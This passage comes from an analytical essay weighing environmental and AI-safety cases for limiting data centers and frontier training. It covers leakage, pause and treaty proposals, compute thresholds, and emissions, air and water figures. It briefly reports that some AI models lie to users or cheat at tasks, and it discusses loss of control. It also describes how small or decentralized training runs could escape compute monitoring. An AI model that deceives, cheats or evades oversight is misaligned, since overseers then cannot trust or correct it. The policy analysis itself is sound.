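The ban raises expected emissions if p, the chance that the project moves, is more than one third. The same calculation applies if part of the computing is certain to move, with p as the share that moves. In general, the break-even value of p is the emission rate at the first location divided by the rate at the second. If a ban moves a project to a cleaner grid, emissions fall even if the move is certain.

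These rates should be those of the power plants that respond to the extra demand, which can change the answer. If a fairly clean grid would meet the demand with gas at 0.5 tonnes, and the destination would use older coal and gas plants at 0.8, the break-even chance rises to 63%.

The best evidence on relocation comes from cryptocurrency mining, which China banned in May 2021. *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) compares places with and without much mining, before and after the ban. Monthly electricity use fell by 1,692 gigawatt-hours in each of four Chinese mining provinces and rose by 419 gigawatt-hours in each of five US mining states, so relocation canceled 31% of the saving. It canceled 37% of the reduction in fossil fuel generation, partly because old American coal plants ran 1.8 hours longer each day. The ban still reduced the two countries'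 combined electricity use and fossil fuel generation.

This probably understates the leakage, because the calculation covers only China and the United States, and many miners went to Kazakhstan. Fortune (2022) reported a study by Alex de Vries and others in the journal *Joule*, which found that Bitcoin's emissions per kilowatt-hour rose from 478 grams in 2020 to 558 in August 2021. De Vries blamed Kazakhstan's old and inefficient coal plants. Total emissions can still fall despite this rise if miners use less electricity.

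If 31% of the computing in the 1 GW example moved, the ban would save only about 0.1 million tonnes a year. AI may not move at the same rate. George and colleagues point out that AI data centers have more fixed equipment than mining farms, but that companies can send computing work to sites in other countries over the network. A planned data center is easier to move than a finished one.

Data centers have moved in several cases. After Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019, developers turned to Johor, across the border in Malaysia. Data Center Dynamics cites analysts who put the investment there at more than 1,800 MW and doubted that large projects would return to Singapore. Architecture of Territory's *The Production of Cloud* (2026), a mapping project at ETH Zurich, shows the cluster spreading north into Malaysia after the ban. Kontinentalist's *Thirsty, Tired, Wired* calls Johor's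 growth a direct result of spillover from Singapore. It also describes a protest over data centers' demand for water in Johor, where the supply is often disrupted.

Singapore generates most of its power from gas, while Malaysia also burns a lot of coal, so the move probably raised emissions per unit of computing. But Johor's 1,800 MW is more than Singapore's 2024 total of 1,400 MW, so some of that capacity would surely have gone to Malaysia anyway.

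American projects have moved much shorter distances. The AI Now Institute describes one that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line to Mississippi, where it affects the same people's air and water. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that a developer withdrew a plan in Matthews, North Carolina, and proposed a similar project about a hundred miles north. These cases show that relocation happens, but not how often. The article also cites Heatmap's count of more than 25 projects canceled in 2025 after local opposition. Nobody seems to have traced where their computing went.

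A carbon price gives companies less reason to leave than a ban does, because they can keep operating if they pay it. In *Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth?*, a study for the German Environment Agency, Schmid, Coroamă and colleagues (2025) concluded from economic theory that leakage from AI data centers under carbon pricing should be moderate. The industry is growing fast and can pass the cost on to customers, while data protection rules and companies' own climate goals discourage some moves. They expect more leakage if countries with dirty electricity end up with spare data centers.

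### What a limit would give up

Critics also point to what society loses when companies build less. The R Street Institute's *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* lists lost investment, jobs, tax revenue and possibly life-saving innovations, and warns that China would gain. Examples of the science at stake include medical research, weather forecasting and AI's recent mathematical proofs. Macdonald's case depends on AI delivering its promised benefits and on most fears about it being unfounded.

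The loss from a limit depends on which uses it displaces. If computing becomes scarcer and more expensive, companies will probably drop the least profitable uses first, which may be trivial. But profit is a poor guide to value, since an advertiser may outbid a university lab. A government that wants to protect science would therefore have to reserve computing for it, as New York's order partly does by exempting sites used mainly for research. Many scientific models, such as the one-gigabyte model for medical scans that Varoquaux and colleagues described, are also small enough to run without a new hyperscale site.

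Critics who stress the lost benefits of blocked projects often also predict that those projects will relocate. According to Truth on the Market, a blocked facility "simply goes elsewhere", and Schrager predicts that another state will build it. If so, the world keeps most of the computing and its benefits, and the main losses are local jobs and taxes, plus the cost of moving. If the project is never built, its benefits and its emissions both disappear. A ban can cause some projects to move and others to be abandoned, but the more of them move, the weaker the argument about lost science.

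### How the campaigners reply

Campaigners answer that critics compare moratoria with rules that don't exist. The United States has no national carbon price, and Brookings itself says the federal government has focused on speeding up permits and expanding energy supply rather than gathering data. Taylor and Levin argue that technology companies make deals in private and have the money to influence politicians, so ordinary regulation relies on a process the industry has captured. They say Buck never explains how the public would gain democratic control over AI.

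In their view, blocking construction is how people without money or connections get a say. By their count, local opposition blocked or delayed about 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025. They quote the antitrust expert Zephyr Teachout: "If you want democratic governance of AI, block datacenters." Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) likewise treats a moratorium as leverage rather than the goal.

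It is fair to compare a moratorium with alternatives that could pass, but the moratorium has to meet the same test. A national moratorium is blocked too. Understanding AI quotes a forecaster who gave the Sanders bill a "less than zero" chance. State and local governments have more options. Utility regulators can already set separate rates, and many towns can attach conditions to a permit. The argument that a halt is the only option fails where officials have those powers and are willing to use them. It is much stronger in a town that has a week to decide on an application and no rules for judging it.

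Campaigners can also point out that a town that turns away a site with gas turbines spares its residents the exhaust and noise, even if the project moves and global emissions don't fall. A council that answers to those residents may reasonably put their health first. But the harm can then fall on a place with less power to refuse, and after the move from Memphis to Mississippi the original neighbors gained little. A national moratorium would stop projects from moving to other states, but not to other countries.

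## The safety case for a pause, and where its aims differ

Some researchers and campaigners want to stop the development of more capable AI because they fear that people will misuse it or be unable to control it. Their argument has little to do with the environment, and most of their proposals restrict the training of new models rather than the construction of data centers.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a full version of the case. The institute is a nonprofit that considers the danger from superintelligence extreme. A model's behavior comes from training rather than line-by-line programming, and nobody can yet read a model's goals from its billions of internal numbers. Some models lie to users or cheat at tasks even though their developers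 try to prevent it. If a system far more capable than people had the wrong goals, it might take control permanently, and developers would not get a chance to try again.

Scher and colleagues write that many experts see around a 10% chance that future AI will cause human extinction. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These estimates are judgments, with no past cases to check them against. But governments already spend heavily to prevent much smaller risks, such as accidents at nuclear plants. A skeptic therefore has to argue that the chance is tiny, not just that it is uncertain.

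### What each proposal would stop

The best-known proposal is an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. If developers didn't stop quickly, governments would impose a moratorium. Other research could continue and existing products would stay on sale, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The signatories wanted confidence that the risks of powerful systems were manageable, but they didn't say who would judge that.

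More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but the companies did not pause. Max Tegmark, who organized it, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom".

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely. By late 2026 more than 134,000 people had signed. The statement gives no compute threshold, so a regulator couldn't tell from the text which training runs to stop.

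Signatories also disagree about what they signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The two descriptions differ in practice only if nobody ever shows that superintelligence is safe, because the prohibition would then be permanent.

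The campaign group PauseAI wants a treaty with numbers in it. Under the version from PauseAI (2025), developers could train a general AI model only with a guarantee of safety if it met any of three tests:

- more than 10^12 parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts
- more than 10^25 FLOP of training compute
- an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge

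The third test in PauseAI's earlier version (2024) was whether a model would exceed GPT-4. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, had complained about similar wording in the 2023 letter, telling Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4 (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). PauseAI exempts narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. It also accepts that the problem of controlling AI may have no solution, in which case the pause would never end.

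Scher and colleagues go further, proposing an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Governments would also restrict research into better algorithms. The halt could last decades. It might end once researchers had a years-long record of solving AI control problems and agreed that their methods worked, and governments could prevent misuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet.

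Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* proposes a pause that would begin only when government safety institutes judge the risk unacceptable. The organization signed *Within Bounds*, so it also supports limits on data centers' energy demand.

Protesters in 2026 asked for less than any of these treaties would require. Understanding AI reports that about 200 people joined "Stop the AI Race" in San Francisco on March 21, the largest AI safety protest in US history at the time. Earlier ones had drawn about 25. The organizers wanted company leaders to promise to pause if all their competitors did too. Michaël Trazzi, the head organizer, chose a request that employees and executives might accept, and left the details of a pause open. He had also taken part in a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in September 2025. Four months later, when a journalist asked its chief executive,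 Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate a pause that every other company joined, he answered "I think so." A conditional promise would not stop any development until every company made it, but making it requires very little of a company.

In London on February 28, PauseAI marched with a left-leaning group, Pull the Plug. When Senator Sanders announced his bill to pause data center construction, he warned that AI would affect "even our very survival as human beings". *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, from the same month, calls for a ban on systems designed to improve themselves autonomously or resist being shut down. Such a ban would limit what systems can do, regardless of their size.

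### Five points of comparison

| | Environmental case | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Emissions, air pollution and water shortages, most of them already happening | Misuse or loss of control, possibly extinction, mostly still to come |
| Thing limited | Construction, power or energy use | Training of more capable models, and sometimes research |
| Geographic scope | Any size for local harms; as wide as possible for the climate | Every country that could train such a model |
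| Condition for lifting | Rules in force on power, water and costs | Agreement that developers can build such systems safely |
| Success | Less total pollution, and no local shortages | Nobody trains a dangerous model |

Climate change can also kill very large numbers of people. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru, another *Stochastic Parrots* author, recalls asking Elon Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. He replied, she says, that climate change would not kill every human, while AI could. Safety advocates give extinction special weight because nobody would be left to recover from it. People who give more weight to harm already under way, or to those least able to protect themselves, can reasonably put the climate first.

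The limits also correspond to very different amounts of electricity. At the speed and power use assumed earlier for Olmo 3's chips, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 870 MWh, which a 100 MW site uses in under nine hours. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban training runs too small to matter much to the climate.

Geographic scope may be the largest difference. A town that turns away a data center keeps its water even if the company builds elsewhere, but a country that stops training only gains time, because the danger depends on whether anyone builds the system. Leakage that removes a third of the environmental benefit could therefore remove nearly all of the safety benefit. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain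 a couple of years. PauseAI still urges individual countries, especially the United States, to act now, but doesn't expect them to hold out alone for long.

Officials can check most of the environmental conditions. New York's halt ends when an agency submits a review, and a regulator can verify whether a site brought new clean power. The safety condition requires researchers to agree about a system that doesn't exist yet, using tests they haven't fully developed. A stricter condition is safer, but it makes an indefinite halt more likely.

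Safety and environmental campaigners could each achieve their aims without advancing the other's. Most of the safety proposals don't restrict inference. As a hypothetical example, suppose that training uses 30% of AI's electricity and inference uses 70%. A safety pause that stopped all training would cut the total by 30%. If companies kept running existing models and their electricity use grew by 20% a year, AI would use as much electricity as before within two years.

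Some advocates hope a pause would change more than AI training. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for one, writes in *Pause World* that the emphasis would move from how much people can build to how much they should. Emily Wurth of Food & Water Watch wants people to ask much the same question about data centers.

### Clean data centers and a small green cluster

Even if every data center ran on newly built clean power and used no fresh water, directly or through its power plants, safety campaigners would want their limit just as much, because a model's capabilities don't depend on how its electricity is generated.

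Most of the climate argument for a limit would disappear, along with the argument about wells and rivers. Neighbors of data centers might still object to noise or the loss of farmland, and households might object to paying for new power lines. Supporters of *Within Bounds* would still complain about mining, and chip factories would still emit carbon. These objections mostly support rules on sites and suppliers. Worries about jobs and deepfakes would also remain.

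A 10 MW cluster on the French grid could run about 8,000 chips. If it were used to train a dangerous model for 90 days, it would perform 2.5 × 10^25 operations, two and a half times PauseAI's threshold and 25 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. The run would emit about 420 tonnes of CO2, less than Google's researchers estimated for GPT-3.

Hardly anyone would object to the site on environmental grounds. It would be too small to be covered by New York's order, the Act awaiting the governor's signature or the 25 MW bans in Ohio. Safety campaigners, however, would see a serious failure of regulation. They would have no reason to object to a coal-powered 500 MW site that only streamed video, but environmental campaigners would fight it.

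Many people want to limit frontier AI for both environmental and safety reasons, and the two views are consistent. But serving both aims takes two kinds of rule, because a limit chosen for one purpose can easily fail to serve the other.

### Efficiency helps the climate and weakens a compute limit

*Green AI* presents getting the same result from less computing as one of the main goals of research, but such efficiency gains are a problem for anyone trying to enforce a pause. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls about threefold every year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years and 4 × 10^22 in five.

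Sixteen chips running at the speed assumed for Olmo 3's would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. After 18 months of progress at the usual rate, the same chips could produce a model that matches one at today's limit within a year. The treaty would forbid this, but inspectors might never find out. The chips would draw about 20 kilowatts, 1/2,500 of New York's threshold.

Supporters of a pause suggest lowering the threshold as algorithms improve, as signatories ask in *Urging an International AI Treaty*, or slowing the improvement itself. PauseAI wants governments to consider limiting the publication of more efficient training methods, and even advances in chips. Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself, partly because progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer design alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. Supporters of *Green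 AI* want to reward some of this same research.

The conflict is limited because some ways of reducing emissions do not affect what a model can do. The table uses the four practices from the Google team's 2022 forecast.

| Practice | Environmental gain | Effect on a safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| Better model designs | 5 to 10 times less computation | A more capable model fits under the same FLOP cap |
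| Better chips | 2 to 5 times the performance per watt | A forbidden run needs less power, so it is easier to hide |
| More efficient data centers | 1.4 to 2 times less energy | Very little |
| Cleaner electricity | 5 to 10 times lower emissions | None |

The last two practices together cut emissions by a factor of 7 to 20, and safety campaigners have no reason to oppose them. They are also unlikely to oppose more efficient narrow models, such as those for medical scans, since both PauseAI and Scher et al. exempt such systems.

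The environmental and safety aims are hardest to reconcile when general-purpose models become more efficient. Model compression, the subject of the Coalition for Sustainable AI's contest, saves energy, but compressing a dangerous model also lets more people run it on equipment that nobody monitors. Scher and colleagues propose controls mainly on training, and they say that controlling inference would take more invasive measures.

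Both groups also lose if developers use better algorithms to train stronger models with the same electricity, because emissions don't fall and the danger grows. Morand and colleagues found that training energy has risen, so this outcome is at least as likely as the one in which efficiency saves energy.

### Large sites are easier to inspect and harder to live beside

Frontier training takes thousands of specialized chips, and Scher and colleagues rely on this to make their agreement enforceable. Inspectors would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory and check what each monitored site was doing. Both they and PauseAI list power use among the signs that could reveal a secret training run, and having fewer sites makes both inspection and detection easier.

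Concentrating computing in one place means more turbines, more noise and heavier demand on one water supply for the neighbors. Some of the laws they have won give companies a reason to spread out. A company that wants 1,000 MW in New York can't get state permits for a single new site of that size under the governor's order, but it could apply for 21 sites of just under 50 MW in different towns. No town would have a giant data center next door, but inspectors would have to visit 21 places instead of one and find out whether the sites were training a model together over the network. PauseAI warns that new methods are making such decentralized training easier.

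Spreading data centers across several towns doesn't necessarily help the environment either. Total emissions stay about the same if the towns share a grid, and small sites may cool their equipment less efficiently. The benefit is local, and greatest where one town would otherwise run out of water or breathe all the exhaust.

A few large sites on clean grids with plenty of water would suit inspectors and limit most of the environmental harm, but some community would still have to accept each site. Governments could pay those communities or give them a vote. A safety treaty alone provides neither payment nor a vote, because its drafters care mainly about access for inspectors.

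A pause also carries a political risk. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse centralized infrastructure and monitoring, but they reply that a private company with superintelligence would concentrate power far more. Critics who already distrust both governments and technology companies may not find that comparison very reassuring.

### The reply from the *Stochastic Parrots* authors

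The 2023 pause letter cited *Stochastic Parrots* first in its evidence that AI poses profound risks. The paper's four listed authors replied on March 31. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify AI-generated media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals (quoted in Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). They objected to what they called imagined "powerful digital minds". They also criticized the Future of Life Institute for longtermism, the view that protecting people who may live in the far future is a moral priority.

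PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes the dangers they considered urgent:

- exploitation of workers and theft of data
- synthetic media, which reproduce oppression and damage the supply of information
- concentration of power in a few hands

DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* called for regulation to focus on "transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices". DAIR is the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google.

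None of the listed dangers is environmental, although Emily Bender and her colleagues had written in 2021 that environmental impact should be the first consideration. Bender did include "profligate use of energy resources" among her concerns in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*. The group's main objection was that a pause would address only the speed of development. If companies resumed after six months with the same aims and owners, the pause would have changed nothing that mattered to the group.

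The signatories were closer to this view than the argument suggested. Yoshua Bengio wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that the growing concentration of power was a reason he signed (Bengio). Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work the letter also cited, took a position between the two sides, telling Reuters that AI doesn't need human-level intelligence to worsen existential threats such as climate change.

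### Dangerous because powerful, or because overrated?

The exchange reflects an older dispute about why AI is dangerous. Safety campaigners think the danger comes from AI becoming so capable, while many of their critics think it comes from people overestimating what AI can do. The same model could pose both dangers. Someone might use it to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital might rely on its bad advice because it was oversold.

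Bender and colleagues compared language models to parrots because the models assemble likely sequences of words without intending to communicate anything. Mitchell restated the point in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026), arguing that people associate fluent language with intelligence but are wrong to infer intelligence from fluency alone.

Critics also argue that talk of doom helps the industry. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* says such talk encourages investment and competition between countries, and lets executives dominate the debate. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among more than 350 people who signed a one-sentence warning about extinction (Goudarzi, 2023). According to Gebru, the coded message is that the right people must control AI to avoid an apocalypse. These criticisms are a good reason not to let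 companies write the rules, but they are little evidence of whether the danger is real. People can exaggerate a real risk for profit, and a pause on training would hurt the companies that supposedly gain from the fear.

The critics' doubts about AI's capability have held up poorly. In 2023 they put "human-competitive intelligence" in quotation marks. By 2026 AI had proved theorems, and fluent wording can't explain that, since computers have checked some of the proofs. Eryk Salvaggio, a critic sympathetic to the 2021 paper, writes in Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* that he has stepped back from the parrot comparison for systems that act as agents. He still uses it for language models, but in a narrower sense that even a very capable system can fit: "systems that produce fluent text with no informed intention and operate without accountability" (*🎯🦜*, Salvaggio, 2026).

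Other critics have changed their views less. In November 2026 Gebru was still telling journalists that "magical machine gods don't exist". The notes for *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode that month of Bender and Alex Hanna's podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, welcome voters' rejection of data centers and refer to "AI safety" grifters. Gebru is right that no machine god exists, but safety campaigners' fears concern systems that companies are trying to build. One of the main reasons for dismissing the possibility that a model would seek power or escape control was that models couldn't do much. Their great skill at mathematics removes that reason, though it doesn't prove that a model would do either.

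The critics' complaints about labor, data and concentrated power don't depend on AI being weak, and may become more serious as it gets stronger. The environmental argument is easier to make if AI is weak. If AI is mostly hype, its electricity is wasted and almost any pollution is too much. If it is powerful, campaigners have to weigh the pollution against real benefits, or appeal to a fixed limit on pollution. They could also weigh the dangers of powerful AI against those benefits, but they would then be relying on the safety case.

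## How large the environmental harm is

The environmental case starts from the premise that scaling up AI does serious harm. The harm to the climate depends on total emissions worldwide. Exhaust, water shortages and higher electricity bills affect particular places, and a national average can hide them.

### World totals

The most widely used estimates come from the International Energy Agency. In April 2025, its *Energy demand from AI* estimated that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world total, and projected 945 TWh for 2030. A year later, its *Key questions on energy and AI* gave 416 TWh for 2024 and 485 TWh for 2025, and kept the 2030 projection at 945 TWh. The projections for faster and slower growth changed more.

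| IEA projection | April 2025 (TWh) | April 2026 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Central case, 2030 | 945 | 945 |
| Fast growth, 2030 | about 1,250 | 1,008 |
| Fast growth, 2035 | over 1,700 | 1,637 |
| Slow growth, 2035 | about 700 | 942 |

The agency lowered its fast case for 2030 even though technology companies plan to spend 75% more in 2026 than in 2025. Memory chips, transformers, gas turbines and grid connections are in short supply, and more spending can't quickly fix the shortages. The higher floor for 2035 is less certain, because the figure is 942 TWh in the agency's data table but still 700 TWh in its text.

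The United States accounted for 224 TWh in 2025, or 46% of the total, followed by China with 117 TWh and Europe with 72 TWh. The IEA expects American use to reach 426 TWh in 2030.

Data centers use much of this electricity for ordinary computing, such as websites, storage and business software, rather than for AI. The agency classes a data center as AI-focused if it has large numbers of servers with specialized AI chips. It expects these sites to more than triple their electricity use by 2030, to about 465 TWh, which implies roughly 150 TWh in 2025. Their share of all data center electricity would rise from a little under a third to about half over that period.

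### A small share of the total, a large share of the growth

Data centers used about 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025, but they accounted for 70 TWh of an increase of about 800 TWh, according to IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. That is nearly 9% of the growth. In the United States they accounted for about half of it. A simple formula connects the two kinds of share:

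- share of growth = share of total × (sector's growth rate ÷ overall growth rate)

Worldwide, data centers started at 1.5% of electricity demand. Their demand grew by 17% while total demand grew by 3%, so they accounted for 8.5% of the growth. In the United States, they started at about 4.7%, and their demand grew by 22% while total demand grew by 2%, so they accounted for about 52% of the growth.

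Data centers' share of the growth in electricity demand matters because new demand affects which power plants utilities build and which old ones they close. They can take up new clean power that would otherwise have replaced coal and gas, even if they use only a small part of a country's electricity.

Any other new electricity demand as large as that of data centers would have the same effect on the grid. But an electric car replaces gasoline and a heat pump often replaces a gas boiler, so part of their demand reduces emissions elsewhere. Most data center demand does not directly reduce emissions in this way.

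### Carbon dioxide

IEA's *AI and climate change*, from April 2025, estimated that generating electricity for data centers emitted about 180 million tonnes of CO2 a year, or 0.5% of the world's emissions from burning fuel. In its central projection, that share rose to 1% by 2030. In its 2026 figures, the agency projects that emissions will reach around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the power sector's total, but it gives no new figure for 2030.

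The 2035 projection depends on electricity becoming cleaner. Data centers emitted about 0.43 tonnes per megawatt-hour in 2024, and the projection implies a rate of 0.29 in 2035. If the rate stayed at 0.43, emissions in 2035 would be more than 500 million tonnes.

Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context* reports that the International Energy Agency, based on its 2025 estimates, expects data centers to make a relatively small contribution to climate change in the short term. Their share of total emissions is small, but the damage is considerable in absolute terms. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency valued the harm from a tonne of CO2 at about $190, which would put the cost of data centers' 180 million tonnes a year at about $34 billion.

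Data centers are among the few sectors, along with road transport and aviation, whose emissions the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected to keep rising until 2030. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA*, an article on the agency's latest World Energy Outlook, that global CO2 emissions may have peaked in 2025 but that the world is still heading for at least 2.4°C of warming.

Average emission rates may understate the effect of recent growth. American data centers used about 41 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024. At the average US rate, generating that extra electricity would emit 14 million tonnes of CO2. If it all came from the plants that adjust their output to demand, it would emit about 30 million tonnes, based on the rate of 0.74 tonnes per MWh given earlier.

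Company reports show rapid growth too. Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, four of the largest operators, together used 110 TWh of electricity in 2024, up 20% in a year. Alphabet's electricity use then rose 37% in 2025, more than twice the rate for data centers worldwide. Its emissions from purchased power, calculated from the local grids where it uses electricity, were 15.15 million tonnes. That equals about 7% of what all data centers would emit if their electricity had the world average carbon intensity. Microsoft reported in 2025 that its total emissions were 23.4% higher than in 2020, the year it promised to become carbon negative by 2030.

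### Electricity for 30 million households

Food & Water Watch and its co-signatories wrote to Congress in December 2025 that tripling US data centers within five years would make them use as much electricity as about 30 million households. Food & Water Watch's *50+ New York Groups Call for Moratorium on New Data Centers* (2025) equates 300 TWh with just over 28 million households, or about 10.7 MWh each. At that rate, 30 million households use about 320 TWh, or 8% of US electricity consumption in 2023.

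This figure is low if it covers all data centers. The agency's projection of 426 TWh for 2030 would supply about 40 million households, and three times the 2025 level would supply 63 million. The signatories may have meant only AI data centers, or the increase rather than the total. Tripling the 2023 level would add about 350 TWh, enough for 33 million households.

The tripling is less certain. The agency expects US data centers' electricity use to grow 1.9-fold between 2025 and 2030. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's latest forecast is that data centers' share of US electricity will rise from 4.7% in 2024 to 11.8% in 2030. Their use would then grow two and a half times if total demand stayed flat, or three times if it rose by a fifth. Food & Water Watch says in its March 2026 report that data centers could use 580 TWh in 2028, which was the top of the laboratory's earlier range. The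 bottom was 325 TWh.

Comparisons with household electricity use are imprecise. In testimony to a House committee, Slocum (2025) equated the 176 TWh that data centers used in 2023 with the use of 14 million households, but at Food & Water Watch's rate the same amount would supply more than 16 million. The electricity claim is sound as an order of magnitude, as long as it isn't read as a measure of AI alone.

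### How much of this a cap on training could reach

Developers rarely publish the energy used to train a frontier model, but it is possible to make a rough estimate from the hardware. Food & Water Watch reports that xAI trained Grok 3, released in February 2025, on 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each drew 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, as the main training chips for Olmo 3 did, the cluster needed 250 megawatts (MW). The length of the run is an assumption:

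- 250 MW × 24 hours × 90 days = 540,000 MWh, or 0.54 TWh

The run's estimated electricity use is about 16 times the estimate for GPT-4. At the average US emission rate, it would produce 189,000 tonnes of CO2. It is only 0.11% of the electricity the world's data centers used in 2025. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since some of the chips may have been idle or installed late, and the run may have lasted longer.

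If five developers each completed one such run a year, their final runs would use 2.7 TWh. Financial disclosures from three AI companies suggest that final runs take 10–23% of research computing. At that share, experiments and failed attempts would bring the total to between 12 and 27 TWh.

| Use of electricity | TWh a year | Share of all data center electricity |
|---|---|---|
| All data centers, 2025 | 485 | 100% |
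| AI-focused data centers, 2025 | about 150 | about 31% |
| All research computing by five developers (illustration) | 12–27 | 2–6% |
| Five final training runs (illustration) | 2.7 | 0.6% |

Newer models have probably used more electricity. If each run kept a 1,000 MW site busy for 90 days, the last two rows would be four times larger. The final runs would then use about 2% of the electricity that data centers used in 2025, and all the research computing would use between 10% and 22%.

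A cap on the size of a single training run would directly affect very little of the harm. A cap that counted all of a developer's experiments together could affect several times as much, but it would still not cover most data center electricity.

The indirect effect could be larger. If the biggest models were never trained, many users would turn to smaller ones that need less energy per request, and companies might build fewer data centers. But a limit on training compute wouldn't stop developers from letting a small model work for longer to improve its answers, or from offering other services that use a lot of energy. According to the IEA, reasoning, video generation and tasks carried out by AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply.

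### Air pollution

Gas turbines release nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, as well as fine particles and formaldehyde. xAI began running turbines at its Memphis site in 2024 without air permits, on the grounds that they were temporary. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, counted 35 turbines there with a combined capacity of about 420 MW. It estimated they could emit between 1,200 and 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which would probably make the site the city's largest industrial source of these gases.

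In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 MW. The permit required pollution controls and limited nitrogen oxide emissions to 87 tons a year. Per megawatt, that limit is roughly a tenth of the law center's estimate for the uncontrolled turbines. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the law center assumed the turbines would run nearly all the time, but modern controls clearly make a large difference.

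Residents' exposure is harder to establish. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels around the site were 79% higher than before xAI arrived. Tests commissioned by the city found no dangerous pollution levels, but they did not measure ozone, the main ingredient of smog. The evidence is strong enough to justify strict permits and continuous monitoring, but not to estimate how many illnesses the pollution caused.

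Other data centers may follow xAI in generating power from gas on site. The IEA estimates that 15,000 to 27,000 MW of on-site gas generation may power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. If those plants ran at 60% of capacity and emitted 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, they would release 32 to 57 million tonnes a year. They would also release exhaust close to the data centers' neighbors. A shortage of turbines may prevent some of the projects.

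Most of the air pollution comes from power plants on the grid. In *The Unpaid Toll* (2024), Han, Wu and colleagues estimated the public health cost with a model from the Environmental Protection Agency. They calculated how much pollution the electricity supply would cause, how the wind would carry it between counties, how much additional disease and early death would result, and what those harms would cost in dollars. They found that the cost of US data centers could reach more than $20 billion a year in 2030, double that of US coal-based steelmaking.

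The $20 billion health cost is about $47 per MWh when spread over the 426 TWh that the agency projects for 2030. Climate damage is about $67 per MWh, at $190 a tonne and the average US emission rate. Health costs are thus comparable to climate costs, though the debate about AI's footprint is mostly about carbon and water.

Han and colleagues also found that the burden per household could be 200 times heavier in the worst-affected communities than in the least affected. Many of those communities are near power plants rather than data centers, so they may get none of the tax revenue and have no vote on the project.

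The $20 billion figure is the upper end of the range and depends on forecasts of demand and of the mix of power plants. Most of it comes from small increases in the risk of death across very large populations, which are inferred from a model and can't be observed directly. But the link between fine particles and early death is well established, and the cost would be serious even if it were much lower.

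The paper estimates that one training run on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 can produce as much air pollution as more than 10,000 round trips by car between Los Angeles and New York. That is about as much as 5,000 American cars produce in a year. This is a real harm for a single model, though small compared with the pollution from the country's more than 250 million vehicles.

### Water

The campaign's water figure is much weaker than its electricity figure. Food & Water Watch says AI data centers could use 720 billion gallons of water a year for cooling alone by 2028, enough for the indoor needs of 18.5 million households. That is 2.7 trillion liters, or about 1.5% of the fresh water the United States consumes.

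The group projects that the same data centers will use 300 TWh, so the 720 billion gallons comes to 9.1 liters per kilowatt-hour. Google's sites average 1.15 liters for cooling. The federal estimates for 2023 come to less than 0.4 liters for all US data centers, because many of them use little or no water for cooling. The group's figure may be realistic for a desert site in summer, but it is far too high for an annual national average.

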